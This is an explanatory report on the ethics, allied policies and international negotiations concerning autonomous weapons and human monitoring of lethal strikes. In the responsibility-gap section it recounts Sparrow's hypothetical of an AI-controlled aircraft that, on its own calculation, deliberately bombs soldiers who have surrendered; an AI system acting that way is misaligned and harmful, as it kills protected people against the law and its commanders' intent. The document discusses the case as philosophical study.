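A lawful attack can still be wrong, and some critics of autonomous weapons would object to them even if every strike were legal. Two cases help test their reasons. In the first, a ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down an incoming missile while a sailor watches, ready to switch the gun off. In the second, software on an armed drone matches a man on a road to a profile of an enemy fighter, and the drone will fire in 40 seconds unless an officer objects. In both cases a person monitors the weapon without approving the shot, yet the drone seems much more troubling.

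### Who is to blame when nobody chose the target?

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, neither can fairly be blamed for it. Society must then either stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

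In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and perhaps the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asked whom we should put on trial for the killings.

The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, or the aircraft may have learned its behavior after they handed it over. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, whose choices their commanders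 don't fully control but who are too young to be blamed for them.

Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He argued that we owe our enemies this minimum of respect, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

One reply is that a military can assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, suggested in a 2013 UN report that assigning responsibility in advance could be a condition for using autonomous weapons. He also suggested recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage afterwards.

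This answers much of Sparrow's objection, because it is less unfair to hold officers responsible for a risk they knowingly accepted. A general who signs for the aircraft can owe the families an explanation and lose his command, but he isn't guilty of bombing prisoners, because he didn't choose to do it. His signature may be enough if the purpose of responsibility is to give families an answer and make the military careful, but not if justice requires somebody who deserves punishment.

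Sparrow's argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a drone with fixed software mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher, the error results from decisions by the people who set its threshold for a match, tested it and sent it to that road, not from a choice by the drone to commit a crime. The argument is much stronger against software that keeps learning in the field.

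Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, though he expected militaries to abandon it. Monitoring avoids the problem only if the monitor could have prevented the strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes Matthias's point that the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behavior, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. An officer who has a clear picture and three minutes to object is responsible for letting the strike go ahead, but would be barely responsible with only four seconds.

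Human approval only partly closes the responsibility gap. Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot decides to fire, but if the marking is wrong, it is unclear who should answer for the error that led to that decision.

### Is a person entitled to a human decision?

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, based his objection on the rights of the person who dies. He argued that nobody may hand a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human judges whether that force is legitimate "in each and every case". (Asaro and Sparrow were among the four founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so both have campaigned on this question.)

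Asaro compared killing in war to a trial. Defendants have a right to argue that a rule doesn't fit their case, and to have a person consider the argument. Trying them by computer would deny them that right, even if the verdicts were more accurate. He argued that in war, too, a person must consider the life that an attack may end.

Heyns described the belief that a human must make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of each life lost, including those of enemy fighters. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms dehumanize their targets by reducing them to data points.

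These arguments apply to monitored weapons as well as unsupervised ones. Asaro acknowledged that having a human on the loop appears to be a middle position, but his test is whether the machine selects or engages a target independently of direct human control. Heyns warned that a monitor may be "de facto out of the loop" if the machine decides in nanoseconds, using information the monitor can't access. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some moral arguments for a ban also support especially strict versions of meaningful human control, the standard many states and campaigners want.

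Still, an officer who studies the man on the road and lets the attack proceed has made a decision about him. The objection applies to an officer who was looking at another screen, and also to one who approves the attack carelessly. Asaro wrote that a poorly trained person who must rapidly confirm a list of targets may be "no better than an automaton". He demands an informed and considered decision.

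The best reply is that soldiers already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gun crew that shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. In a later paper, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to that paper, calls the difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

Mines are a poor example for that reply, because many critics of autonomous weapons object to mines too. Sparrow condemned anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and Heyns listed the lack of human judgment among the reasons for banning them. Artillery is a harder case for the critics, but they can answer that the gun crew has at least decided to attack a particular trench at a particular time. With an autonomous weapon, sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place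 of the attack, according to *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

That difference is real, but it is one of degree. A drone that may attack only one trench during the next five minutes leaves little more to chance than a shell does, while one that may attack any matching man in a district for six hours leaves far more.

### Blame without control

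Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's killing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger that people will blame the nearest human anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

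Her examples are civilian. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news coverage focused on the operators' mistakes, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. In aviation, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft even though computers control much of the flight.

The closest parallel to monitoring a weapon is the 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

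Much like the safety driver, an officer who monitors strikes must watch a machine that is usually right and intervene when it suddenly isn't. Elish's argument therefore applies mainly to monitoring and hurried approval. If a weapon has no supervisor, there is no monitor to blame, though the commander who launched it might be blamed instead.

Her argument also complicates the reply to Sparrow. Assigning responsibility in advance to a captain with 40 seconds and five screens could create a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to assign it to whoever set the time limit and the number of screens. Champagne and Tonkens's requirement that the responsible person have high standing helps, provided that person can change those conditions as well as answer for them.

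Unfair blame isn't inevitable. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer and its software, not on the technicians, who couldn't see the fault on their screens. Inquiries had been under way for months before the public learned of the accidents, and a military could follow that example by waiting for an investigation before naming anyone. Elish's argument therefore counts against monitoring that gives people duties they can't perform, but not against all monitoring.

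### Machines that don't panic

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, killing fewer civilians even if they still made mistakes. He also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classified as illegal.

Heyns took the argument seriously despite his doubts about autonomous weapons. Robots don't act out of revenge, panic or fear. A soldier who sees an unknown figure may shoot at once to survive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. Heyns noted that if machines did follow the laws of war better than people, militaries might be obligated to use them.

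Suppose that frightened soldiers at a checkpoint would wrongly fire on 10 of every 100 civilian cars, and that software would wrongly fire on only 2. (The numbers are invented, and Arkin's claim is about what machines could achieve.) Anyone who insists on a human decision must then explain why it is worth the lives of the people in the other eight cars. Heyns acknowledged that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify letting them do it.

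Asaro answered that the machine's error rate is an empirical question, while its authority to kill is a moral one. The distinction is sound, since a stranger who would make better medical decisions than you doesn't gain the right to make them for you. But a patient who refuses the stranger's help mostly risks their own life, while the people in the cars have no choice about the risk they face.

Asaro's other reply is more persuasive. If software is that good, it can advise soldiers without taking over their decision. At the checkpoint, the military could require both the soldier and the software to identify a car as hostile before firing. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would wrongly fire on only 0.2 of every 100 civilian cars, because the soldiers would also misjudge about a tenth of the 2 cars the software got wrong. Automation bias makes people repeat a machine's mistakes, so the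 real figure would probably be between 0.2 and 2. Requiring both to agree would also let more attackers through, and it works only if the soldier has time to answer.

Under monitoring, the soldier's panic matters less because the soldier can stop an attack but can't start one. However, a frightened soldier may be slow to stop a bad attack, and if the soldier does nothing, the software's two mistakes go uncorrected.

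A better record in each battle might not mean fewer deaths overall. Heyns worried that governments would go to war more readily if they didn't have to risk their own soldiers. He also pointed out that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not do. *Crimes of dispassion* challenges the idea that a lack of emotion makes killing more humane, arguing that autonomous weapons dehumanize the people who use them as well as their targets, partly by making killing routine. This concern is serious, but killing could also become routine for an officer who approves 60 strikes an hour from a list.

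### Protecting the people under attack

Commanders have a moral duty to protect their own forces and the civilians in their care. When a missile is seconds from a ship, waiting for approval of each shot could breach that duty, while firing automatically at an object with nobody aboard does little harm. Although Asaro insists on human decisions, he listed missile defenses and supervisory systems among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt.

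This argument supports human monitoring, but it doesn't justify removing the monitor, because a sailor who can switch off the gun doesn't slow it down.

A broader version of this argument is that militaries should use autonomous weapons whenever doing so reduces the danger to their own troops. Asaro answers that remotely piloted drones already take soldiers out of danger while leaving the decision to fire with a person. Heyns adds that autonomous weapons may shift the risk to the other side's fighters and civilians. The duty to protect therefore justifies removing human approval only where waiting for it would lead to deaths.

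### Has the commander already decided?

The legal argument that a commander can judge an attack before activating the weapon has a moral counterpart. A commander who sets the limits and accepts a known rate of error has arguably already made the moral decision, and the machine only carries it out. Heyns (2017) described humans as remaining in the "wider" decision-making loop even when a computer plays a significant part in selecting the target and releasing force.

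We judge the use of many other weapons this way. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the deaths, even if nobody could have predicted whom the shells would kill. The argument also weakens the case for a responsibility gap, since the commander's decision can be praised or blamed like any other.

But if the commander's decision is morally complete at launch, monitoring is unnecessary too. Defenders of monitoring who rely on this argument alone are also defending weapons that nobody watches. To justify keeping a monitor, they must argue that the commander's decision can become wrong when the facts change.

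The commander has also decided only on a description of the target, and some descriptions leave out most of what matters. "Anything flying at this ship at 300 meters a second" leaves out very little, but "a man with a rifle near the bridge" could be a soldier, a shepherd guarding his flock, or a fighter looking to surrender. Limits on area and time reduce the number of men the drone might misjudge, but the commander still hasn't judged which of these any particular man is.

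### The missile and the man

The arguments differ in how well they explain why the ship's gun seems more acceptable than the drone.

| Argument | Gun that shoots down a missile | Drone that attacks a man | Does it separate the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Weak, if the gun follows fixed rules | Weak if the software is fixed, stronger if it keeps learning | Only if the drone's software learns |
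| Dignity | Nobody is in the missile | Applies unless the officer really considers the man | Yes |
| Moral crumple zone | Applies if the sailor can't intervene in time | Applies if the officer can't check in time | No |
| Fewer casualties | Favors the gun if it makes fewer fatal errors than a crew | Favors the drone if it makes fewer fatal errors than soldiers | Not in principle |
| Duty to protect | Strong, because waiting could sink the ship | Weak unless the man is about to attack | Usually |
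| Prior decision | Strong, because the description leaves out little | Weak, because the description leaves out a lot | Yes |

The dignity argument depends on whether the target is a person, the protection argument on how much harm a delay would cause, and the prior-decision argument on how much the commander could judge beforehand. These arguments can support different conclusions about the same case.

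The missile launcher near the bridge is equipment, but it has a crew. A ban on weapons that target people might allow a monitored battery to destroy it, although Asaro's principle would still require someone to consider the crew's lives. The prior-decision argument is fairly strong here, because people operating a missile launcher are almost certainly soldiers. The duty to protect is also a reason to attack quickly if the launcher is about to fire, but it is a much weaker reason to skip approval if the launcher is parked for the night.

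An aircraft diving at a ship is a harder case because the crew may have only seconds to respond, and the aircraft could have a pilot aboard or be an airliner carrying 290 people. Asaro's demand for a human decision in every case would forbid automatic fire unless a treaty made an exception. Heyns objected more narrowly to losing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which leaves room for automatic defense when deliberation is not feasible.

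The case of the man on the road is different if he isn't about to attack anyone, because the drone could wait for an officer's approval. The main risk would be that he might get away. Someone who prefers the 40-second countdown has to explain why that risk justifies killing him if the officer is busy.

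## What have US allies decided?

British policy requires human involvement that suits the context, which may or may not mean that a person approves each attack. It would not automatically rule out a drone that fires after a 40-second countdown. NATO's principles and past French and Dutch positions also do not rule out weapons that select targets within limits set by a person. Australia has published principles but no standard for the officer monitoring the system.

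None of these positions is a response to the US targeting publication of April 2026. Most are years older, and the British minister whose remarks drew attention in May spoke about four weeks before Bloomberg reported on the publication. The positions show what allies were already willing to accept, but not what those allies think of the US revision.

### What Britain means by "context-appropriate"

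The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry says this could mean, for example, supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand. It adds that constant supervision could unnecessarily restrict a weapon's performance, such as when a ship must shoot at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

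Britain allows human monitoring and, in some circumstances, less than monitoring. Its Ministry of Defence also says that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and won't develop any. These positions are compatible because the ministry's term is narrower than the US term "autonomous". US policy classes a drone that searches a valley for any launcher of a certain model as autonomous. Britain might not count that drone as fully autonomous, because the commander's choice of valley, model and time could qualify as human involvement.

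The UK Ministry of Defence sets detailed rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). For every agreed use of a system, staff must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and they must review how people exercise control if the use changes. They must also assess how every mode and level of autonomy affects people. For example, if a rocket battery could either wait for approval or fire after a countdown, staff would have to assess both settings.

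Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers software that only gives advice, including tools that recognize objects in surveillance images or propose courses of action. When AI advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends but does not require that staff identify other sources of information and where they come from. Doing so might help an officer notice an outdated entry in a target database.

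Senior review at the Pentagon depends mainly on whether a weapon is meant to select its own targets, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence rates the ethical risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The ministry sends the most serious cases to its second permanent secretary (a top civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. A weapon that chooses its own targets could therefore avoid the UK's highest level of review if officials believed its safeguards worked.

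The publication binds the ministry's staff, but it isn't a statute. Staff may tailor requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note describes much of the text as an "aiming point or ideal end state".

JSP 936 also says that British policy rests on "meaningful human control", the term campaigners use for a stricter standard. In the British version, context-appropriate human involvement achieves that control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British government defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, applies the idea to a system's whole life. An engineer's design decision can therefore form part of human control, although the engineer will never see the target.

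The campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons are "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group was responding to contracts for Asgard, the British Army's targeting program. The criticism is fair of the phrase itself, since nobody could tell from it how long an officer must have to veto a strike. JSP 936 requires staff to write a more specific answer for each system, but outsiders can't judge those answers unless the ministry publishes them.

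### Did Britain decide to let AI choose targets?

Reports in June 2026 that Britain might let AI choose targets trace back to Charles Clover's 30 May article in the Financial Times, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The article describes a debate among ministers and officials, some of whom wanted human involvement to be optional, but doesn't report a decision.

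Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told Clover that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries won't care about having one. He said some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The article contains no separate statement from the Ministry of Defence, but Carns insisted that his views fitted current policy and that Britain would stick to its "strict rules and regulations".

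Carns was right if he meant that nobody has to approve each strike, because Britain's 2022 policy already allows preset limits instead of real-time supervision. But making human involvement itself optional would contradict that policy, which calls weapons without such involvement unacceptable. The article's opening makes the existing British rule sound stricter than it is by describing a constraint that humans should always choose the targets.

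Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put great pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians.

Britain may still change its rules. In February 2026 the government began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying its regulations must fit "the current era of threat". According to MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), the government foresees in its Defence Investment Plan of 30 June some weapons that strike without a person authorizing each attack. Britain's 2022 policy had already left room for such weapons, though MiGFlug, an aviation website, presents them as a break with the past. If its account of the plan is accurate,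 the announcement is still significant as a spending decision.

The UK Ministry of Defence has also changed how its work is checked. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that a new £100 million taskforce for adopting AI is exempt from some normal financial and procedural controls, and that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert advisory group. Losing the panel may matter less for weapons than it seems, because the panel had no power to make decisions and the ministry acknowledged in 2022 that it had played no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

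Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked systems meant to help it make and carry out targeting decisions faster. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, says the first parts were due in 2026. The network doesn't require Britain to replace human approval with monitoring, though it could add to approvers' workload.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, expects people to move from "in" to "on" the loop. According to *Роботи с морал*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report of his interview with The Guardian, he doubted in 2014 that autonomous drones could follow the law of war, but changed his mind because warfare had sped up and generative AI had appeared. He now thinks programmers could build moral limits into the weapons. This is one former official's opinion, but it shows that the idea has support outside the armed forces.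 The government that has since taken office shares the ambition for military AI and has "doubled down" on it, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

### NATO, Australia, France and the Netherlands

NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. That ability is consistent with human monitoring, and the principles don't require a person to approve each attack. They are political commitments, so each member's own law and rules still govern its forces.

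Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires that the use of AI be lawful, follow values-based principles, and have controls in proportion to the risk. An essay on The Cove, written by a soldier for other soldiers and not on behalf of the government, argues that the policy doesn't tell a commander what standard to apply when AI recommends a strike. The essay also says that Australians deployed with allies in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. If so, an American software designer could have more influence than Australia's published policy on how an Australian officer checks a target.

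In 2021, the French defense ministry's ethics committee, which only advises, recommended giving up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by commanders. It accepted weapons that automate some decisions, including engagement, within limits that commanders set.

The Dutch government accepted in 2016 that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control. It followed the advice of two bodies, which held that people exercise this control in a "wider loop" by defining the targets and deciding whether to deploy the weapon. By that reasoning, a weapon could be under meaningful human control even if nobody could stop it after launch, so the Dutch standard could require less control at the moment of firing than human monitoring with a working veto does.

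| Ally and text | Must a person approve each attack? | Is monitoring allowed? | How far the text binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 policy and JSP 936 | Not in every case | Yes, and preset limits may be enough | Compulsory within the ministry, with room to tailor |
| NATO, 2021 principles | No | Yes, by implication | Political commitment |
| Australia, 2026 policy | No standard set, according to The Cove | Not settled | Departmental policy |
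| France, 2021 committee opinion | No | Yes, within a commander's limits | Advice to the minister |
| Netherlands, 2016 position | No | Yes, and some weapons could go unmonitored | Government policy |

Rules of engagement for a particular operation can be stricter than any of these texts, and governments usually keep them secret.

### One launcher, three countries

Allies can all accept human monitoring in principle and still struggle to carry it out jointly. For example, an American AI system might nominate a missile launcher near a highway bridge as a target, a British headquarters might approve the strike, and an Australian aircraft might carry it out.

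The British officer first sees a map, an image and a confidence score. The officer needs to know whether a score of 94% means that the software was right in 94% of tests or only that the image closely resembles a launcher. In The Cove's scenario, an allied intelligence team has spent 16 hours building the case for a target, and the Australian commander has never met any of its members.

JSP 936 requires a responsible official to be satisfied that foreign AI or related data meets British policy before British forces use it. But that check can't cover every target, and it may be out of date once the Americans retrain the model.

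The British officer then approves the strike under British rules, but that approval doesn't release the Australian crew from their duty to follow Australian law and rules of engagement. Britain and Australia, unlike the United States, are parties to Additional Protocol I. The three countries agree on most of the basic law but may differ on details, such as how certain they must be before attacking.

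Countries often place national caveats, or restrictions, on what their forces in a coalition may do. Australia, for example, might forbid its aircraft to strike a target that only software has identified, or require an Australian officer to approve each strike near houses. Coalitions commonly give such an officer a "red card", the power to refuse a mission for that country's forces. For the caveat to work, the officer must know that AI nominated the target. An article in The Cove suggests flagging recommendations based on an ally's data or a recently updated model.

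A human's failure to respond could be especially dangerous if the countries use different defaults. An American system set for monitoring might pass a target on as "cleared" after four minutes without an answer. An Australian crew used to human approval might think "cleared" meant that somebody had checked the target. The crew would then attack a target that nobody had reviewed, even though each country had followed its own procedure. A coalition could avoid this by recording whether a person approved the target or merely didn't object.

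Extra national checks take time. If the three countries each need three minutes and work one after another, the checks take nine minutes, but the launcher leaves after six. Checking at the same time would be faster, but if all three countries relied on the same outdated American record, the second and third checks might catch almost nothing.

A Dutch air strike in Iraq, in which AI had no known part, shows how relying on allies' information can weaken a country's veto over targets. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, setting off a huge secondary explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had the right to refuse the target, but a Dutch commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that the country had depended heavily on its partners' information.

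### Shared software and shared data

NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025 for its operational command. Officers from many member countries can therefore work with the same map and target data, but the purchase doesn't give them the same rules for approving a strike. It also doesn't show which governments use Maven in their own operations, since officers can use it at a NATO headquarters even if their own governments haven't bought it.

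RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* lists better cooperation with NATO as a possible benefit of Britain's new network. Closer connections would also make national caveats harder to enforce. A country can keep its own aircraft out of a strike, but once its drone sends a radar track to a shared network, an ally may use the track to aim a weapon that fires without human approval.

JSP 936 is stricter about foreign AI that British forces use than about British AI or data that allies use. An official "must" be satisfied about the foreign AI, but only "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that allies will use British AI or data in line with British policy. The difference is understandable, because Britain can't supervise an ally's headquarters, but it means British data could contribute to a strike that British rules would forbid.

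Allies can also be hit by mistake. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was also considering whether the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, limiting the drones to a type of target without also enforcing a geographic boundary would not have prevented the accident.

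### When is an ally responsible for helping?

If the supposed launcher turns out to be a bus and the strike is unlawful, Australia is responsible for what its aircraft did. Whether Britain and the United States are also responsible depends on what they contributed and what they knew.

The usual starting point is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state break international law if the helper knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helper did it. The articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the unlawful act.

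An honest American mistake in nominating the bus would probably not meet that test. The case would be stronger if American officials knew that the software often confused buses with launchers but didn't warn their allies. Britain did more than supply information, because its headquarters approved the strike. A separate rule on directing another state's unlawful act could apply if the British officer actually controlled the Australian mission and knew the circumstances that made the act unlawful.

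Automated data sharing makes it harder to prove what a country knew. A country that sends thousands of radar tracks a day may not know which of them its allies use in a strike. That is a reasonable defense after a first mistake, but it becomes much weaker if an investigation finds that the shared data led an ally to attack buses and the country then keeps sending the same data without correcting it or asking how the ally checks its targets.

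## What has the international debate over autonomous weapons produced?

International talks on autonomous weapons have produced draft rules but no treaty. Governments hold the main talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

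The current draft calls for human control and judgment, but it almost certainly doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Human monitoring with a working veto could satisfy it, and limits that a commander sets before launch might sometimes be enough.

### A forum where one state can block the rest

The convention works through protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India, and they decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This slows the talks, but any rule they adopt will have passed without objection from the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

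The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later passed the work to a group of governmental experts. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as governments commented.

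In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that this text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. The statement didn't commit them to any particular rule. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a 55% majority of its membership, but the convention doesn't decide by majority vote.

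### What "meaningful human control" means

Many of the states that want a treaty, and the campaigners who support them, want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It chose "meaningful" partly to exclude cases where a person presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening.

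People have since filled in the phrase in different ways:

- In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with the possibility of intervening, and accountability.
- In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre asked for informed decisions about using the weapon, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in trained hands.
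- In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

The three versions of the standard apply differently to the rocket battery that fires after four minutes unless an officer objects. Under the Horowitz and Scharre version, a commander who understood the battery and the area could meet the standard before switching the battery on. The Article 36 version would also require that the officer have a real chance to intervene, so an officer watching five screens might not be in meaningful control. The philosophers' version requires that somebody understood how the battery would behave, but it doesn't necessarily require an operator to do anything during the attack.

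In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. An officer who can veto a strike but doesn't know that the software confuses milk tankers with launchers would have less control than they appear to have.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, US officials argued that control and judgment are different. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if they just approved its recommendations by reflex. Automation can also help a weapon do what its commander intended. A crew has less control over a homing missile in the last seconds of flight than over a hand-guided one, but the homing missile may be less likely to hit a house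 next to the target.

The US argument is right that human approval can be reflexive, but campaigners added "meaningful" to "human control" to address that problem. In practice, the two sides disagree about when human involvement can end. A commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does afterwards. A government that wants to field drones that hunt for targets where communications are jammed therefore has good reason to prefer "judgment".

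### What the draft requires of people

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in a session that began on 4 September 2026 and ran past midnight. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon, roughly, as a system that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the adoption that the group understood this description to depend on what a system can do. He said the group had considered and rejected wording about the purpose of a system's design. The Pentagon's directive classifies systems by intended use instead, so a battery with an automatic mode that nobody plans to use could be autonomous under the group's description but semi-autonomous under the directive.

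In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is also unclear in the US directive. He said it means a group the attackers themselves have chosen, such as a particular formation. A system that picks objects from within a category counts as autonomous, so a drone that searches for any launcher of one model is autonomous under both texts. His explanation is less helpful for the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, because officers chose the formation but the drones must work out which tanks belonged to it.

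The wording on human control changed several times. A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (December 2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". "Human" no longer clearly applies to "control" in this version, so a reader might ask whether a machine could exercise that control. Greece told the group that it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

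Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. It says the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the legal scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. These changes matter for monitoring because an officer can supervise a weapon only if its behavior is reasonably predictable, and investigators need traceable records to find out whether the officer had a fair chance to stop it.

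### Would monitoring be enough?

In den Bosch raised the issue himself in 2025. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of a women's peace organization, he asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target".

On the last day of the September 2026 session, Türkiye said the draft's references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the draft to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person had authorized beforehand. Nobody asked for the floor to disagree, but the delegates were tired, so their silence is weak evidence that they agreed.

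The positions of the governments that joined the consensus are better evidence. Russia says states should choose their own forms of control, British policy accepts preset limits instead of real-time supervision, and the United States permits autonomous weapons that have passed its reviews. These governments are unlikely to have accepted a text they thought required a person to approve each attack.

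The July 2026 draft could still rule out some monitored weapons, because it prohibited using an autonomous weapon if users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that attacks vehicles on a crowded road might fail that test if the officer monitoring it has only four seconds to object. It would fail because nobody could limit the harm, not because the officer was monitoring.

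A Lieber Institute post concludes that the final report does little more than restate existing law. If so, the draft changes little about monitoring, which the law of armed conflict already accepts for some weapons in some places. An agreed restatement still has some value, because a government that accepts the text will find it harder to deny later that people must exercise some control.

### Two tiers, and the Red Cross's rules

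Many governments and campaigners support a "two-tier" approach that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed this structure in the draft. Supporters of the approach disagree substantially about which weapons to ban.

The narrow version of the ban covers only weapons that already cannot be used lawfully, so it would clarify the law without further restricting law-abiding militaries. Stop Killer Robots wants a broader ban that also covers any autonomous weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

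The ICRC also wants to go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

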